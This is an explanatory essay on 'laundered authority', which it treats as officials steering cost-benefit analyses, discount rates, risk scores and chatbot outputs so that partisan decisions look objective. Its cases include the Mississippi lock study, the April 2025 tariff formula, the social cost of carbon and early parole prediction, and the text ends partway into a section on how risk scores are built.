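# How AI outputs are used to make partisan decisions look objective

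## What laundered authority is

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, cancelled grants flagged by staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. According to CBS News, the DOGE staff acknowledged that they had not examined the applications. They used ChatGPT to help write reasons for ending the grants on diversity, equity and inclusion grounds.

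The episode is a recent case of an old practice. Laundered authority is the standing that a contested choice gains when its makers present it as the result of a neutral method that they in fact steered. Sometimes people in a political dispute also pass off a machine's answer as the work of staff or experts. The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash into the takings of a legal business so that all of it looks legal. In politics, the makers of a decision mix their preference into a procedure that people already trust, such as a cost estimate or an expert report. The two computed procedures that matter most in recent disputes are risk scores and large language models (LLMs). A risk score is a number that estimates the chance of a later event, such as rearrest, from a person's record and traits. An LLM, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, produces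 text in answer to a written request, called a prompt.

### From a contested choice to a moved blame

In an invented example of the practice, a county has to close one of its two libraries, Riverside or Hillcrest. Hillcrest's neighbourhood votes for the party out of power. Residents disagree about what a library is for. Some want to keep the busier branch, and others want to protect the branch whose neighbours have the fewest books and computers at home. The county's leaders replace this contested choice with the technical question of which branch has the lower "community value".

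Staff rate each branch from 0 to 100 on visits and on need. Riverside gets 80 for visits and 30 for need, while Hillcrest gets 40 and 90. If visits have a weight of *w* and need has a weight of 1 − *w*, Riverside scores 30 + 50*w* and Hillcrest scores 90 − 50*w*. They tie when *w* is 0.6. With equal weights, Hillcrest leads 65 to 55. With a weight of 0.7 on visits, Riverside leads by the same margin. The leaders try both weightings, keep 0.7, and publish the resulting scores of 65 for Riverside and 55 for Hillcrest.

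Newspapers, other commissioners and perhaps a judge treat the weighting as a matter for specialists and accept it in place of their own judgment. When Hillcrest's residents protest, the leaders point to the score, which shifts the blame from the people who chose the weight to the arithmetic. Lawyers for the US government tried something similar in the humanities case, arguing that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

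The leaders in this example practise open use, which means they name the machine and offer its supposed neutrality as the reason to accept the decision. They rely on calculation's reputation for taking no side. In hidden use, someone presents a machine's output as the work of staff, police or experts to borrow their standing. An aide might, for example, have a chatbot write the case for closing Hillcrest and issue the text as a report by the county's library planners. Readers would trust the report because they suppose that trained people visited both buildings and thought about them. To challenge open use, a critic has to show that someone steered the machine, but a critic of hidden use must first show that a machine was used.

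Open use relies on mechanical objectivity, the ideal of reaching a result by fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgment. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces this ideal to the makers of scientific atlases in the later nineteenth century. Earlier atlas makers had taken pride in picking the typical or ideal specimen. Their successors saw that choice as a temptation and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, which offered "freedom from will" because a device without a will could not distort a picture to fit a favored theory. *Picturing Objectivity* (2006) recounts how twentieth-century scientists questioned the ideal and gave interpretation a larger place again, but it remained influential in public offices. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) attributes its spread there to distrust. Porter observes that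 economists who carry out cost-benefit analysis (adding up a policy's expected gains and losses in money and comparing the totals) may work close to power because others assume that rules dictate their figures. Theirs is "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". The presumption is only partly true, since Porter also finds "surreptitious acts of judgment" beneath the routine sums of accountants. A fixed rule removes judgment from the calculation, but somebody still has to choose the rule, and in the library case the entire political dispute is over *w*.

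### Agency laundering

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), worked out in detail how blame moves. They begin with responsibility. On their view a person is morally responsible for an outcome when she had a duty that covered it, when her action is a key part of the explanation of it, and when she had the capacity to act responsibly, which includes access to the relevant facts. Being responsible then has a definite content: other people may properly ask her for her reasons, and she should be able to give them. Agency laundering is obscuring one's own moral responsibility by letting a technology or process act, so that others do not demand an account. A person does it when she meets five conditions together:

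1. She is morally responsible for some domain.
2. She ensures that some other process, person or entity plays a causal part in what happens there.
3. She credits that process, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so, she obscures how far she herself caused the result.
5. As a consequence, she fails to account adequately for events that were hers to answer for.

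Their simplest example involves no computer. A university department chair wants to abolish phlogiston studies, an invented field named after a substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. She could cut the courses herself, but she wants to avoid angering the phlogiston scholars, so she hands the curriculum to a committee of people she knows want the field gone. When the scholars complain, she answers that the committee decided. The curriculum was her job (condition 1), the committee's vote helped cause the change (2), and by appointing the committee she implied that it would weigh the evidence fairly (3). The vote hides her part in arranging the result (4), and she explains to her colleagues why she set up a committee when she owed them her reasons for ending the field (5). What she did is wrong even if phlogiston studies deserved to be abolished.

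The fifth condition matters most, as a second version of the story shows. This chair also wants the field gone and knows that any full committee will have a majority against it. But she delegates because she believes that a department should govern itself. The first three conditions hold, and the fourth plausibly does too. The fifth does not, because she only has to explain why she formed the committee, and she can do that honestly.

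Agency laundering hides who is responsible for a choice, while laundered authority makes the choice look better founded than it is. The two overlap, but laundered authority can occur without agency laundering. For example, a county leader might choose the weight in a score to favor closing Hillcrest, then say, "I closed Hillcrest, and the score proves me right." The leader takes full responsibility for the closure, but the score still gives it laundered authority.

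Agency laundering can also happen without laundered authority, and a real case from the same philosophers comes close to this. From 2012 the school district of Houston, Texas, used a commercial system called EVAAS to estimate each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results, and in the first three years it "exited" between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils' progress is not the same as one teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its agency, because it gave dismissed teachers a faulty explanation of why they had lost their jobs. Nothing in their account suggests that the district tuned the scores to remove teachers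 it had already picked out, which would be the kind of steering that laundered authority requires. They leave open whether agency laundering has to be intentional, but think that their definition allows for the inadvertent kind.

Several older labels cover parts of the same ground, and the best known is "mathwashing." Word Spy's *mathwash* entry defines the verb as using mathematics or logic to make something subjective look objective, and traces it to a Twitter post by Fred Benenson on May 9, 2016, which complained that the word "algorithm" lent objectivity to arbitrary features of software. The label fits open use of AI well but hidden use badly, since chatbot text presented under a planner's name displays no mathematics. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses "ethics sink" for a case in which people mistake an AI system for a moral agent,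 and the mistake hides the fact that nobody is answering for the outcome. Some philosophers hold that such gaps in responsibility can be real, because a learning machine may behave in ways that no maker or owner could foresee. Rubel and colleagues take no position on that, but they warn that a manufacturer who claims its system was too opaque for anyone to predict may be laundering its agency by making that claim.

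### Separating laundering from honest reliance

Officials have to rely on methods that other people built, and they often have good reason to. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) grants that AI advice can improve poor decisions and bring expertise to people who could not otherwise afford it. It also warns that LLMs carry values from their training and from corporate design decisions, which users may unknowingly adopt if they take the answers for neutral information. That mistake may make a decision worse, but it is not laundering, because the user did not steer the answer. A test for laundering therefore has to look for steering, and three questions reveal most of it.

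**Did the makers fix the method before they knew the answer?** Dated votes and saved file versions can settle this, but a person can know an answer before anyone computes it. The scheming chair appointed her committee before it voted, and she already knew how it would vote. A method can also change after it is fixed. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that when an agency updates an AI system in a way that substantially changes outcomes, it has in effect amended the rule the system applies and should give public notice, as it would for other rule changes.

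**Would they have accepted another answer?** This is the most important of the three questions, but its answer is the hardest to prove because nobody can observe it directly. Indirect evidence can include discarded drafts, a public promise to abide by the result, or an earlier occasion when the method went against its users and they complied. The question also helps avoid a false alarm. Both department chairs foresaw how their committees would vote, so a test of foreknowledge alone would also condemn the democratic chair, who would presumably have accepted a vote to keep phlogiston studies.

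**Can an opponent see the method and rerun it?** An opponent needs the data and weights to check a formula, and the exact prompt, model version and discarded answers to check an LLM's output. A written explanation is a poor substitute. Caputo points out that courts that demand explanations of AI-assisted decisions invite rationalisation after the fact, and learn only that the agency can produce a convincing explanation. He proposes a standing file on each system, with its purpose, test results and a log of changes, to be included in the record a court reviews. Houston's teachers had no such file. EVAAS was proprietary, and the district told them that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. This secrecy does not prove steering, but it prevents opponents from checking for it.

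In an honest version of the library case, the commissioners debate the weights in public and vote for equal ones before staff have counted any visits. They publish the formula and promise to close whichever branch scores lower. Riverside, which is in the chair's own district, loses 55 to 65, and she closes it. A resident who thinks use should matter more downloads the figures, raises its weight to 0.7, and shows that Hillcrest would have closed instead. The resident has a good political argument about the weight but no grounds to claim the result was rigged. Equal weights may even be a foolish choice, since the test can detect steering but can't show whether the method is good. The decision is as political as before, but the commissioners made their judgment in public, and people can vote them out for it.

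In the dishonest version, the chair has already promised colleagues that Hillcrest will close. An aide gives a chatbot both sets of figures and asks which branch to close, and it answers Riverside. The aide adds a sentence about the county's duty to taxpayers, and the answer is still Riverside. A third prompt describes need as "hard to measure", and the chatbot recommends closing Hillcrest. The county announces that an independent AI analysis supports the closure, but doesn't release the prompts or the two earlier answers. The aide chose the method after seeing its result, would have accepted no other result, and left opponents unable to rerun the analysis. Opponents would be even worse off if the aide had put the same text under the library planners' letterhead, because they wouldn't know there were prompts to ask for.

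## How cost-benefit analysis turned political choices into calculations

US officials have worked with adjustable settings like the library weight *w* for ninety years. Congress first gave them a reason to in the Flood Control Act of 1936, which allowed federal work on rivers where "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs many of the country's locks, dams and levees, had to calculate both. According to the National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), Congress will fund a water project only if its benefits are calculated to exceed its costs.

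When congressmen pressed the Army Corps of Engineers for a dam, its engineers could now answer with a benefit-cost ratio. Porter thinks this protection from political pressure explains much of the Corps' preference for numbers. But a pass mark also rewards anyone who can change the result. A dam with benefits worth 95% of its costs gets nothing, while one at 105% can be built, so supporters of a dam that falls just short only have to shift a doubtful forecast by about a tenth. They never have to argue in public that their valley deserves the money more than another.

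Ronald Reagan extended the cost-benefit test from river projects to federal regulation with Executive Order 12291 of February 17, 1981. Where the law left agencies the choice, he told them not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. For any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, they had to send a written analysis to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for review. Bill Clinton replaced the order on September 30, 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. He kept the analysis and the review but asked only that benefits "justify" costs, and he told agencies to consider fairness and other effects that are hard to quantify.

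OMB set the rules for doing the analysis. Under George W. Bush, it issued a handbook, Circular A-4, in September 2003. The handbook told agencies to discount future effects at 3% and 7% a year in separate calculations, and to focus on effects on people in the United States, reporting any effects abroad separately. Joe Biden's OMB rewrote the circular in November 2023. It cut the standard rate to 2%, gave agencies more room to count effects abroad, and let them give a dollar more weight when it goes to a poor household. On January 31, 2025, Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14192, which ordered OMB to withdraw the rewrite and restore the 2003 text. A rule with long-term benefits could therefore pass the test in 2024 and fail it in 2025 with no new evidence about its effects.

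### Discounting

The yearly markdown is called the discount rate. If a benefit *B* arrives in *t* years and the rate is *r*, its present value is

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

A loss of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $138 today at a discount rate of 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent that loss. If it costs $100 now, it passes a cost-benefit test only at 2%. If it costs $40, it passes at 2% and 3% but not at 7%. The choice of rate matters much less over short periods: a loss of $1,000 in five years is worth $906 at 2% and $713 at 7%. An official who picks the rate therefore has much more influence over a rule on nuclear waste or the climate than over one on factory ladders.

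None of the three rates is arbitrary. OMB took 7% as an estimate of what private capital earns before tax, reasoning that a rule that displaces investment should return at least as much as the investment would have. The 3% rate came from the average inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years, which OMB used as an indication of how people weigh spending now against spending later. Biden's OMB repeated that calculation with newer bond yields and arrived at about 2%, so on this point the 2023 revision is better described as an update than a reversal.

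Bond yields, though, reflect how living people treat their own money, so they cannot settle what the living owe to people born in 2100. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is "ethically indefensible". Others reply that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them, and that a zero discount rate could demand almost unlimited sacrifice from the present. Even the 2003 circular let agencies also use a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. For such rules, the choice of rate is partly a moral judgment, which an agency hides if it reports only the final total.

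### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated dollar value of the damage done by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Most of that damage will occur decades or centuries from now and outside the United States, so the estimate depends largely on how Circular A-4 treats future damage and damage abroad. Agencies first had to face the question of what cutting emissions is worth in court. George W. Bush's transportation department had left carbon out of its cost-benefit analysis for a fuel-economy rule, and in 2008 a federal appeals court held that the value of cutting emissions "is certainly not zero".

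The Obama administration set up a working group of agencies, which ran three existing economic models of climate damage and published its first figures in 2010. The table gives the main figures since then for a ton emitted in 2020, in approximate 2020 dollars.

| Year and administration | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Obama | The whole world's | 3% | 32 |
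| 2016, Obama | The whole world's | 3% | 51 |
| 2017, Trump | The United States' | 3% | 7 |
| 2017, Trump | The United States' | 7% | 1 |
| 2021, Biden (interim) | The whole world's | 3% | 51 |
| 2023, Biden (Environmental Protection Agency) | The whole world's | 2% | 190 |
| 2025, Trump | Nobody's, unless a statute requires a figure | None | None |

Newer versions of the three models raised the figure between 2010 and 2016. In 2017, Trump's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept the models but changed the two settings. Counting only domestic damage cut the figure to about a seventh, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut it to about a seventh again. Together, these changes lowered the figure from $51 to $1 without any change to the climate science.

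Both settings have serious defenders. An American agency answers to American voters, and under the 2003 circular it was supposed to focus on them. But a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and if every country counted only the damage at home, all of them would emit too much. The United States also benefits when other governments count the harm their emissions do to Americans. The 7% rate is harder to defend here, because the circular itself included a warning that effects on later generations might call for a lower rate.

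The Biden administration's $190 estimate of the social cost of carbon reflected both new science and the choice of a lower discount rate. In 2021, the old models gave $76 at a rate of 2.5%. The 2023 models, which the EPA rebuilt after advice from the National Academies of Sciences, gave $120 at a near-term rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. So roughly $44 of the increase came from the new models and $70 from the lower rate.

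On the first day of his second term, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In May 2025, OMB told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it.

In each of these rounds, the settings moved in the direction that suited the administration's climate policy. That alone is not laundering, because the technical documents named the settings and usually gave results for others, so a reader could see that a new government had brought new values. It becomes laundering when an official cites $190, or $1, as what the economists found and leaves out the choice of settings that produced it.

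### Air pollution without a dollar figure

Analysts also choose which benefits to count. In 2011 the EPA estimated that a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. Cutting the toxic pollutants would bring only $4 million to $6 million in benefits that the agency could put a dollar value on. But the same filters would also catch fine particles (PM2.5), and counting those health gains raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Trump's EPA decided in 2020 that these side benefits should not be the main justification for the rule, and Biden's EPA reversed that decision in 2023. The lawyer Jeff Holmstead of Bracewell (2026) told the *New York Times* that business groups had long complained that the government gave PM2.5 too much weight when it set limits on other pollutants.

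In January 2026 the EPA went further. In a final rule on emissions from gas turbines, it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. Reilly, in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (2026), called this a major break from precedent. The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Health Policy Watch. It promised to keep estimating the emissions and to return to dollar values once it trusted the modelling. Under Biden, according to Newsday, the agency had estimated that its proposed PM2.5 standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent.

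The complaint about precision has some merit. A headline of "$77 for every $1" gives the top of a range, and the figure depends on the dollar value assigned to a statistical life, which Newsday also notes Republican and Democratic administrations have set differently. But the usual remedy for a shaky estimate is a wider range. When compliance costs are given in dollars and avoided deaths are not, the avoided deaths count as zero in the total, whatever the accompanying text says. An EPA spokeswoman rejected that reading, telling Carrier Management (2026) that not monetizing an effect "DOES NOT equal" failing to consider it.

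She may be right about the law. Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Michigan Public (2026) that the agency has to consider health but doesn't have to do so in any particular way, and that it has never put a dollar value on the benefits of some of its rules on hazardous pollutants. He added that nobody can do a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis without trying to put a dollar value on both costs and benefits. Joe Goffman, who held the same post under Biden, complained to Bloomberg Law, in *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, that the public had lost a way to understand what the agency's decisions were worth.

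### Sweeney and the Mississippi locks

In those disputes, the governments announced that they had changed the method. In the Corps' study of the Upper Mississippi, officials changed the method inside the agency and presented the result as the agency's analysis.

Most locks on the river are 600 feet long, but a modern tow of fifteen barges is nearly 1,200, so the crew has to split the tow and take it through in two halves. This adds 45 minutes to an hour. In the 1990s the Corps spent more than $50 million studying whether to lengthen the busiest locks. Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist since 1978, led the economics team from 1993 until June 1998. In February 2000 he gave a sworn account of what followed to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures. *Senate Hearing 106-809* includes his account and a list of supporting memos.

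The value of a longer lock depends on how many barges will be waiting at it decades from now, which depends on what shippers do when queues make barges more expensive. Earlier Corps studies had assumed that shippers would pay any price. Sweeney's team assumed that grain could go to railways, ethanol plants and feedlots instead, and used a parameter called N to set how readily it would. They based their first value for grain, 2.0, on geometry. If a river port is surrounded by uniform farmland, farmers use the barge when it saves them enough to cover the haul to the port, so the port draws grain from a circle whose radius grows with the saving. If congestion halves the saving, the radius halves and only a quarter of the grain still comes, because (1/2)² = 1/4. With N at 1.5 about 35% still comes, and with N at 1.2 about 44%. A lower N therefore results in more barges in the forecast queue and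 a higher estimated value for a longer lock.

With N at 2.0, the locks failed the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. In August 1998, outside experts put N for grain between 1 and 2. The Corps' own panel of economists chose 1.5, and the locks still failed for the whole fifty-year period. Mark Burton, an economist at Marshall University, then reviewed the model and recommended 2.0.

In September 1998, a project manager passed on a general's guidance in an email: if the demand curves did not capture the need for improvements, "we have to figure out some other way to do it". In May 1999, after a closed meeting with barge and grain companies, a planning chief repeatedly asked Richard Manguno, who had taken over the economics, which value of N would justify the locks. Manguno did not give a number. Sweeney said a colleague in the room told him that Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the district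 in charge of the study, then said he had worked it out himself and it was about 1.2. On May 27, Mudd called Manguno and told him to use 1.2.

Mudd based his N on the experts' view that farmers near the river had fewer alternatives. He gave eastern Iowa an N of 1.0, central Iowa 1.5 and western Iowa 2.0, then averaged them, weighting each region by how much grain it sent to the river. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, for instance, the average is 1.2. Sweeney objected that N is an exponent, and that averaging exponents does not average the curves they belong to. He was right, but the error was small. With those shares and a saving cut in half, the three regions together would keep 44.6% of their grain on the river, against 43.5% for a single curve at 1.2, so the error by itself slightly understated the case for the locks. A more serious objection was that Mudd had taken one year's grain data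 from one state and applied the result to every farm shipment on the system.

N was one of four changes. McLeod, in *Did the Corps Cook the Books?* (2000), set them out for readers along the river:

- Grain's N went from 2.0 to 1.5 and then to 1.2.
- Towboats can help one another through a crowded lock, which saves about 20 minutes a time. The team's model had them doing so in more than half of the passages at busy locks, and managers capped it at 5%.
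- The allowance for cost overruns fell from 35% to 25%, although the building method was new to the Corps.
- Savings on future repairs, which the engineers had put at nothing, became large.

Together, the four changes made the project pass the cost-benefit test, but only narrowly. The Corps now showed that extending seven locks would bring net benefits of $11.026 million a year, before subtracting wider environmental costs. A preliminary estimate put those costs at $10.5 million a year, which left $526,000. Sweeney concluded that undoing any one of the changes would have made the project fail. Even on the altered figures, the best plan was to delay building until 2011.

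The Army's inspector general reported in December 2000 after a ten-month investigation. Investigators found evidence against three officers and cleared six other officials, according to CBS News' *Army Corps Engineered Numbers*. They concluded that Mudd had personally directed the change to a key statistic, and that two generals had helped create a climate in which the Corps gave up its objectivity. They alleged no crime, but blamed the Corps' wish to enlarge its construction budget and its habit of treating the barge industry as a customer. The three officers received letters of admonishment.

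Mudd, by then retired, never accepted the finding, and his statement in the U.S. Senate's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002) raises serious objections to it. He pointed out that 1.5 was only the midpoint of a range of expert guesses, and that Manguno had sworn he could not rule out 1.2. He added that Robert Hauser, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois, had written that the Corps still assumed shippers were far more sensitive to price than his own estimates from the 1980s implied, and that the National Research Council had found Sweeney's model unfit for use. The council did advise against using the model's results, but it also criticised the original 2.0 because the Corps had never checked it against what shippers actually did. It found the new approach to repair savings sensible, though it thought a 25% allowance for overruns was probably too low.

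So 1.2 may not have been a bad number, but the way the Corps chose it was a problem. Managers rejected 2.0 and then 1.5, each supported by economists, and stopped asking when they reached a value that justified building locks. Mudd's own account does not dispel this concern. In *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001), Sweeney's lawyers at Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) cite Mudd's testimony to the inspector general that he had joked, before giving the order, that 1.25 would justify the project. They also quote him writing "I've killed that idea" to his general about a proposal to spend two or three more months on the model.

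The lock project continued after the scandal. In 2006 John Paul Woodley, the Army's civilian head of the Corps, still called the cost-benefit case "uncertain" and "inconsistent" (MPR News, *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly*, 2006). Congress nevertheless authorised seven new 1,200-foot locks in 2007, overriding Bush's veto of the bill, and in 2022 the Biden administration put $732 million towards the first of them. Congress had the right to authorise the locks, and could have done so in 1999 without a cost-benefit analysis if its members had been willing to say that they wanted the locks and would pay for them.

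### The tariff formula of April 2025

The Mississippi model was too complicated for most people to question. The formula behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2, 2025 fits on one line. The Office of the US Trade Representative reasoned that working out the effect of every foreign tariff, tax and regulation was close to impossible, and that the trade deficit with each country could stand in for all of them. It then solved for the tariff that would bring that deficit to zero. If *m* is what Americans import from a country, *x* is what they export to it, ε is how strongly imports fall when their prices rise, and φ is how much of a tariff reaches import prices, the tariff is

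τ = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

with ε taken as a positive number. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so, as Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out, both can be ignored. What remains is the deficit divided by imports. For China in 2024 that was $295 billion over $439 billion, or 67%. The White House presented the 67% as the tariff that China charged the United States, halved it, and announced 34%. Countries with small deficits got 10%, and so did countries such as Australia that buy more from Americans than they sell to them, for which the formula would have given a tariff below zero.

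The constants cancel only because of the values the office chose, and those values were open to doubt. Its own explanation cited recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run, then picked 4 and called that conservative. It justified the low φ, as the Tax Foundation notes, with a sentence about the small effect of earlier China tariffs on retail prices. But φ in the formula concerns the price at the border, where importers had paid nearly the whole tariff. Economists at AEI, the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calculated that this one error inflated the rates about fourfold. Running China's figures through the alternatives shows how much depends on the two constants:

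| ε | φ | Tariff attributed to China | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 67% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 18% | 9%, raised to the 10% minimum |
| 2 | 0.25 | 135% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 36% | 18% |

If the office had used the border figure and kept ε at 4, no country's tariff would have exceeded 14%, according to NBC Philadelphia. The National Taxpayers Union reports that several countries' rates also changed considerably when the *New York Times* used average trade for 2020 to 2024 instead of 2024 alone. Alberto Cavallo, the Harvard economist whose research on prices the office had cited, said it was not clear that the office had used his findings properly, according to Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025).

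The tariff formula had some basis in economics. LAist credits the administration with accepting that tariffs raise prices and that higher prices reduce imports, but notes that the formula applies one rough rule to bananas, oil and cars. The deeper weakness came before the calculation, when the administration relabelled other countries' trade surpluses with the United States as tariffs. This presented a contested claim, that every deficit is evidence of cheating, as a column of percentages. A country can also run a surplus because it sells vanilla or oil and is too poor to buy aircraft.

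Within a day, people noticed that several chatbots proposed much the same formula when asked for a simple way to even out trade deficits. Marsh, in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026), adds that the chatbots also warned that the method was crude and risky, but calls the link to the White House "admittedly unprovable". An official in a hurry could easily think of dividing a deficit by imports without a chatbot's help, and no known document shows that a chatbot supplied the formula.

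Trump suspended most of the higher tariff rates on April 9, 2025, and replaced them over the summer with others, many of them negotiated. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The formula's errors played no part in the ruling. The trade office's list of trade actions shows that Trump ended the tariffs the same day and imposed a temporary import surcharge under the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such a surcharge to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

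### When the sums change minds

The history of leaded petrol suggests that governments would not do better without cost-benefit analysis, even though officials can bend the calculations. Reagan's administration took office planning to loosen the limits on lead, and a task force under Vice-President George H. W. Bush took up the question. EPA analysts then priced the damage that lead did to children's health and to car engines. They found that the benefits of a tighter limit were well above the costs, even without the most disputed item, the effect on adults' blood pressure. In 1985 the agency cut the limit from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1, effective the following January. The administration accepted the opposite of the answer it had wanted, which is a strong sign that it used the analysis honestly.

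The Corps' chief, Lieutenant General Joe Ballard, made a similar claim for his agency in 2000, when he told senators that only 16% of its studies ended in construction. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since projects can also be dropped because local partners or Congress will not pay. The locks are a better example. Sweeney's team had built a model sound enough to show that the project was not justified, and it took four separate changes to reverse that result. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel credited Sweeney's disclosures with preventing the waste of hundreds of millions of dollars.

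Sweeney could make his case because the Corps had to write its assumptions down. The strongest argument for rule-bound numbers is that critics can challenge a published calculation line by line, which they can't do with a minister's instinct. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, reviewed the Corps' plan to deepen the Delaware River. It found credible support for benefits of $13.3 million a year, compared with the $40.1 million the Corps had claimed. The AEI economists found the misplaced constant in the tariff formula within days. They thought the formula had no basis in theory or law, but because it was published, they could also show that it was wrong on its own terms.

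Outsiders can do this more easily when an agency has already run a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes each doubtful setting in turn, reruns the calculation, and reports whether the answer flips. The tariff table above is a small example. Since 2003, Circular A-4 has called for a formal analysis of uncertainty in rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more. An official can fairly rely on an answer that holds under every reasonable setting, but if the answer flips, the choice of setting determines the decision, and a named person should defend that choice.

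Whoever runs the analysis still decides which settings count as reasonable. In November 1998, the Corps published a sensitivity analysis of the Mississippi locks covering several growth forecasts and several values of N, the highest of which was 1.5 for grain. Readers outside the Corps could not see how the locks fared at 2.0, the value Sweeney's team had started with and Burton would recommend again four months later.

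## How risk scores in parole, bail and immigration detention were set and reset

In 1926, Illinois prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police searched his office and found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor, hoping to contain the scandal, appointed a commission of independent experts. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, worked out how to turn a prisoner's record into a number. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces today's risk scores back to Burgess and a few of his contemporaries.

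### Numbers for distrusted parole boards

Burgess studied 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled from three prisons. He compared them on 21 factors, including type of offence, age, work record and previous crimes, and worked out which kinds of men had broken parole less often than average. A man got one point for each factor on which he belonged to a better-than-average group, and every factor counted the same. Schuessler, who later wrote a history of parole prediction, reprinted the original table, which covers 1,000 of the men:

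| Points | Men | Minor violations | Major violations | All violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

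The table makes the method look somewhat better than it was, because Burgess assigned the points using the same men whose results he then tabulated. Even so, the spread is wide, and a parole board could hardly ignore it.

Burgess's 21 factors included race or nationality and "social type", with categories such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. His private notes on the neighbourhood factor had separate entries for Black neighbourhoods. Almost nothing in the score concerned how a man had behaved in prison, so Stevenson and Cox read it as a ranking of fixed criminal types rather than a measure of reform. They connect it to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and note that Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, but they say these origins do not by themselves condemn the scores in use now.

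Illinois adopted the method in 1933. The state employed sociologists to apply it to male prisoners of the state penitentiary who came before the parole board, according to Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*. In 1936, Burgess still called the average man "doubtful, critical, hostile to parole" in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*.

The federal Board of Parole began using risk scores in the 1970s, when critics were attacking parole decisions as unequal and unexplained. Hoffman, who directed the board's research, conceded in *Federal Parole Guidelines* (1975) that unguided discretion could lead to "arbitrary and capricious decision-making". His team built the Salient Factor Score from the records of prisoners released in 1970. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*,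 the board piloted the score in 1972 and adopted it after it held up on two further samples of prisoners.

One version of the score had seven items: prior convictions, prior commitments to prison, age at first commitment, whether the offence involved car theft or cheques, any past failure on parole or probation, opiate dependence, and six months of recent work or study. Prisoners scored from 0 to 11, and a high total meant a good prospect. The board then combined the score with the seriousness of the offence in a grid that gave a usual range of months to serve. Officials could go outside the range if they wrote down their reasons. A federal statute later required such guidelines and allowed departures only for good cause (*Geraghty v. United States Parole Com'n*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 1982).

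The board's use of the score was close to honest reliance on a method, because the board tested the score on people outside the group used to build it, and anyone could see when it made an exception. The number of months in each cell of the grid was still a policy choice, since a rearrest rate cannot determine how long a bank robber should stay in prison. Revisions up to 1981 also removed several items unrelated to criminal record. Unemployment may help predict rearrest, but that does not settle whether a government should keep people in prison longer for having been unemployed.

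### Four choices behind a score

Anyone who builds a risk score has to choose what to predict, which records to learn from, where to draw the line between "low" and "high", and what officials should do with the people in each band.

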